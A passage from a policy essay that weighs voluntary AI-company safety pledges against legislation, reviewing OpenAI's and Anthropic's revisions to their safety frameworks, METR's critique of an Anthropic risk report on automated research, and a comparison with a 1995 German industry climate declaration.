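Their other objection is more serious. The chief executive can reject the advice of OpenAI's internal safety group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The framework also gives the company more freedom to release dangerous capabilities if its rivals have done so. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, but the clause still loosens its safety pledge just when rapid progress has brought several companies close to the same capability and none wants to be last.

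Rost records that outside observers described Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a weakening. The revised security standard no longer required protection against some thefts of model weights by employees. Anthropic published the revision about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company may have concluded that the old requirement was unrealistic, which is easier to see once engineers try to meet it. But if the requirement had been law, Anthropic would normally have needed a regulator's agreement to relax it days before it applied.

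In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a larger promise, to pause development on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, and promised regular risk reports instead. It argued that governments had acted slowly, and that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument about competition is reasonable, and it is also what critics of pledges had predicted.

Those reports show how a voluntary system handles rapid capability change. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied partly on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By the autumn, METR was measuring that kind of acceleration.

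The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for rapid capability change. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by a factor of less than two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that in it Anthropic called it plausible that the factor had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Early in November, according to Cotra, Anthropic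 wrote in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Supporters of pledges can reasonably claim some of this as a success. No law required Anthropic to write the threshold or show METR its internal data. The announcement came only about three months after the public denial, so an annual audit might have missed the change. But Anthropic chose the threshold, decided when it had reached it, and gave the public a more confident account than it gave its reviewer. A legislature relying on the August report would have had the weaker of those two accounts.

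The record is short and mostly covers two companies, which publish more than their rivals. So far it supports the critics. Companies have used their freedom to revise their rules both to improve them and to escape them, and the largest retreats came when a promise had begun to limit what they could release or build.

### A late law and a missing one

Rapid progress changes how much harm is done when a government accepts a pledge instead of a law, but none of this shows that it makes that choice more likely. Officials who worry that a statute will go out of date may prefer a pledge, while officials alarmed by the latest models may want a law sooner.

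The German industry declaration of 1995 may have delayed an energy tax by about four years. When the tax came, it applied to much the same factories and fuels as it would have in 1995. If the recent trend lasted, an AI law delayed that long would apply to systems twelve doublings further on. It could still govern whatever came next, but it could do nothing about weights already published or an attack that had already happened.

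Delaying an AI law could also improve it. Legislators could learn from two years of voluntary testing which tests work and which thresholds become obsolete, then use those lessons in a law passed in 2029. Climate policy lacks this benefit because governments have known for decades that burning less coal lowers emissions, so they would learn little by waiting another two years. The delay is only worthwhile for AI if the companies' evidence reaches the people who write the law, and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence in METR's assessment from the public.

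Premise 4, that no difference between the two cases breaks the mechanism, still holds under rapid change, because a pledge can still persuade politicians to wait. But the climate comparison is a poor guide to the consequences of waiting. The critics' charge is now mostly about timing, so asking only whether a law eventually passes is also misleading. If a senator argues in 2027 for waiting one more year to see whether the White House accord works, that year would contain three doublings at the recent pace, and the accord's auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.
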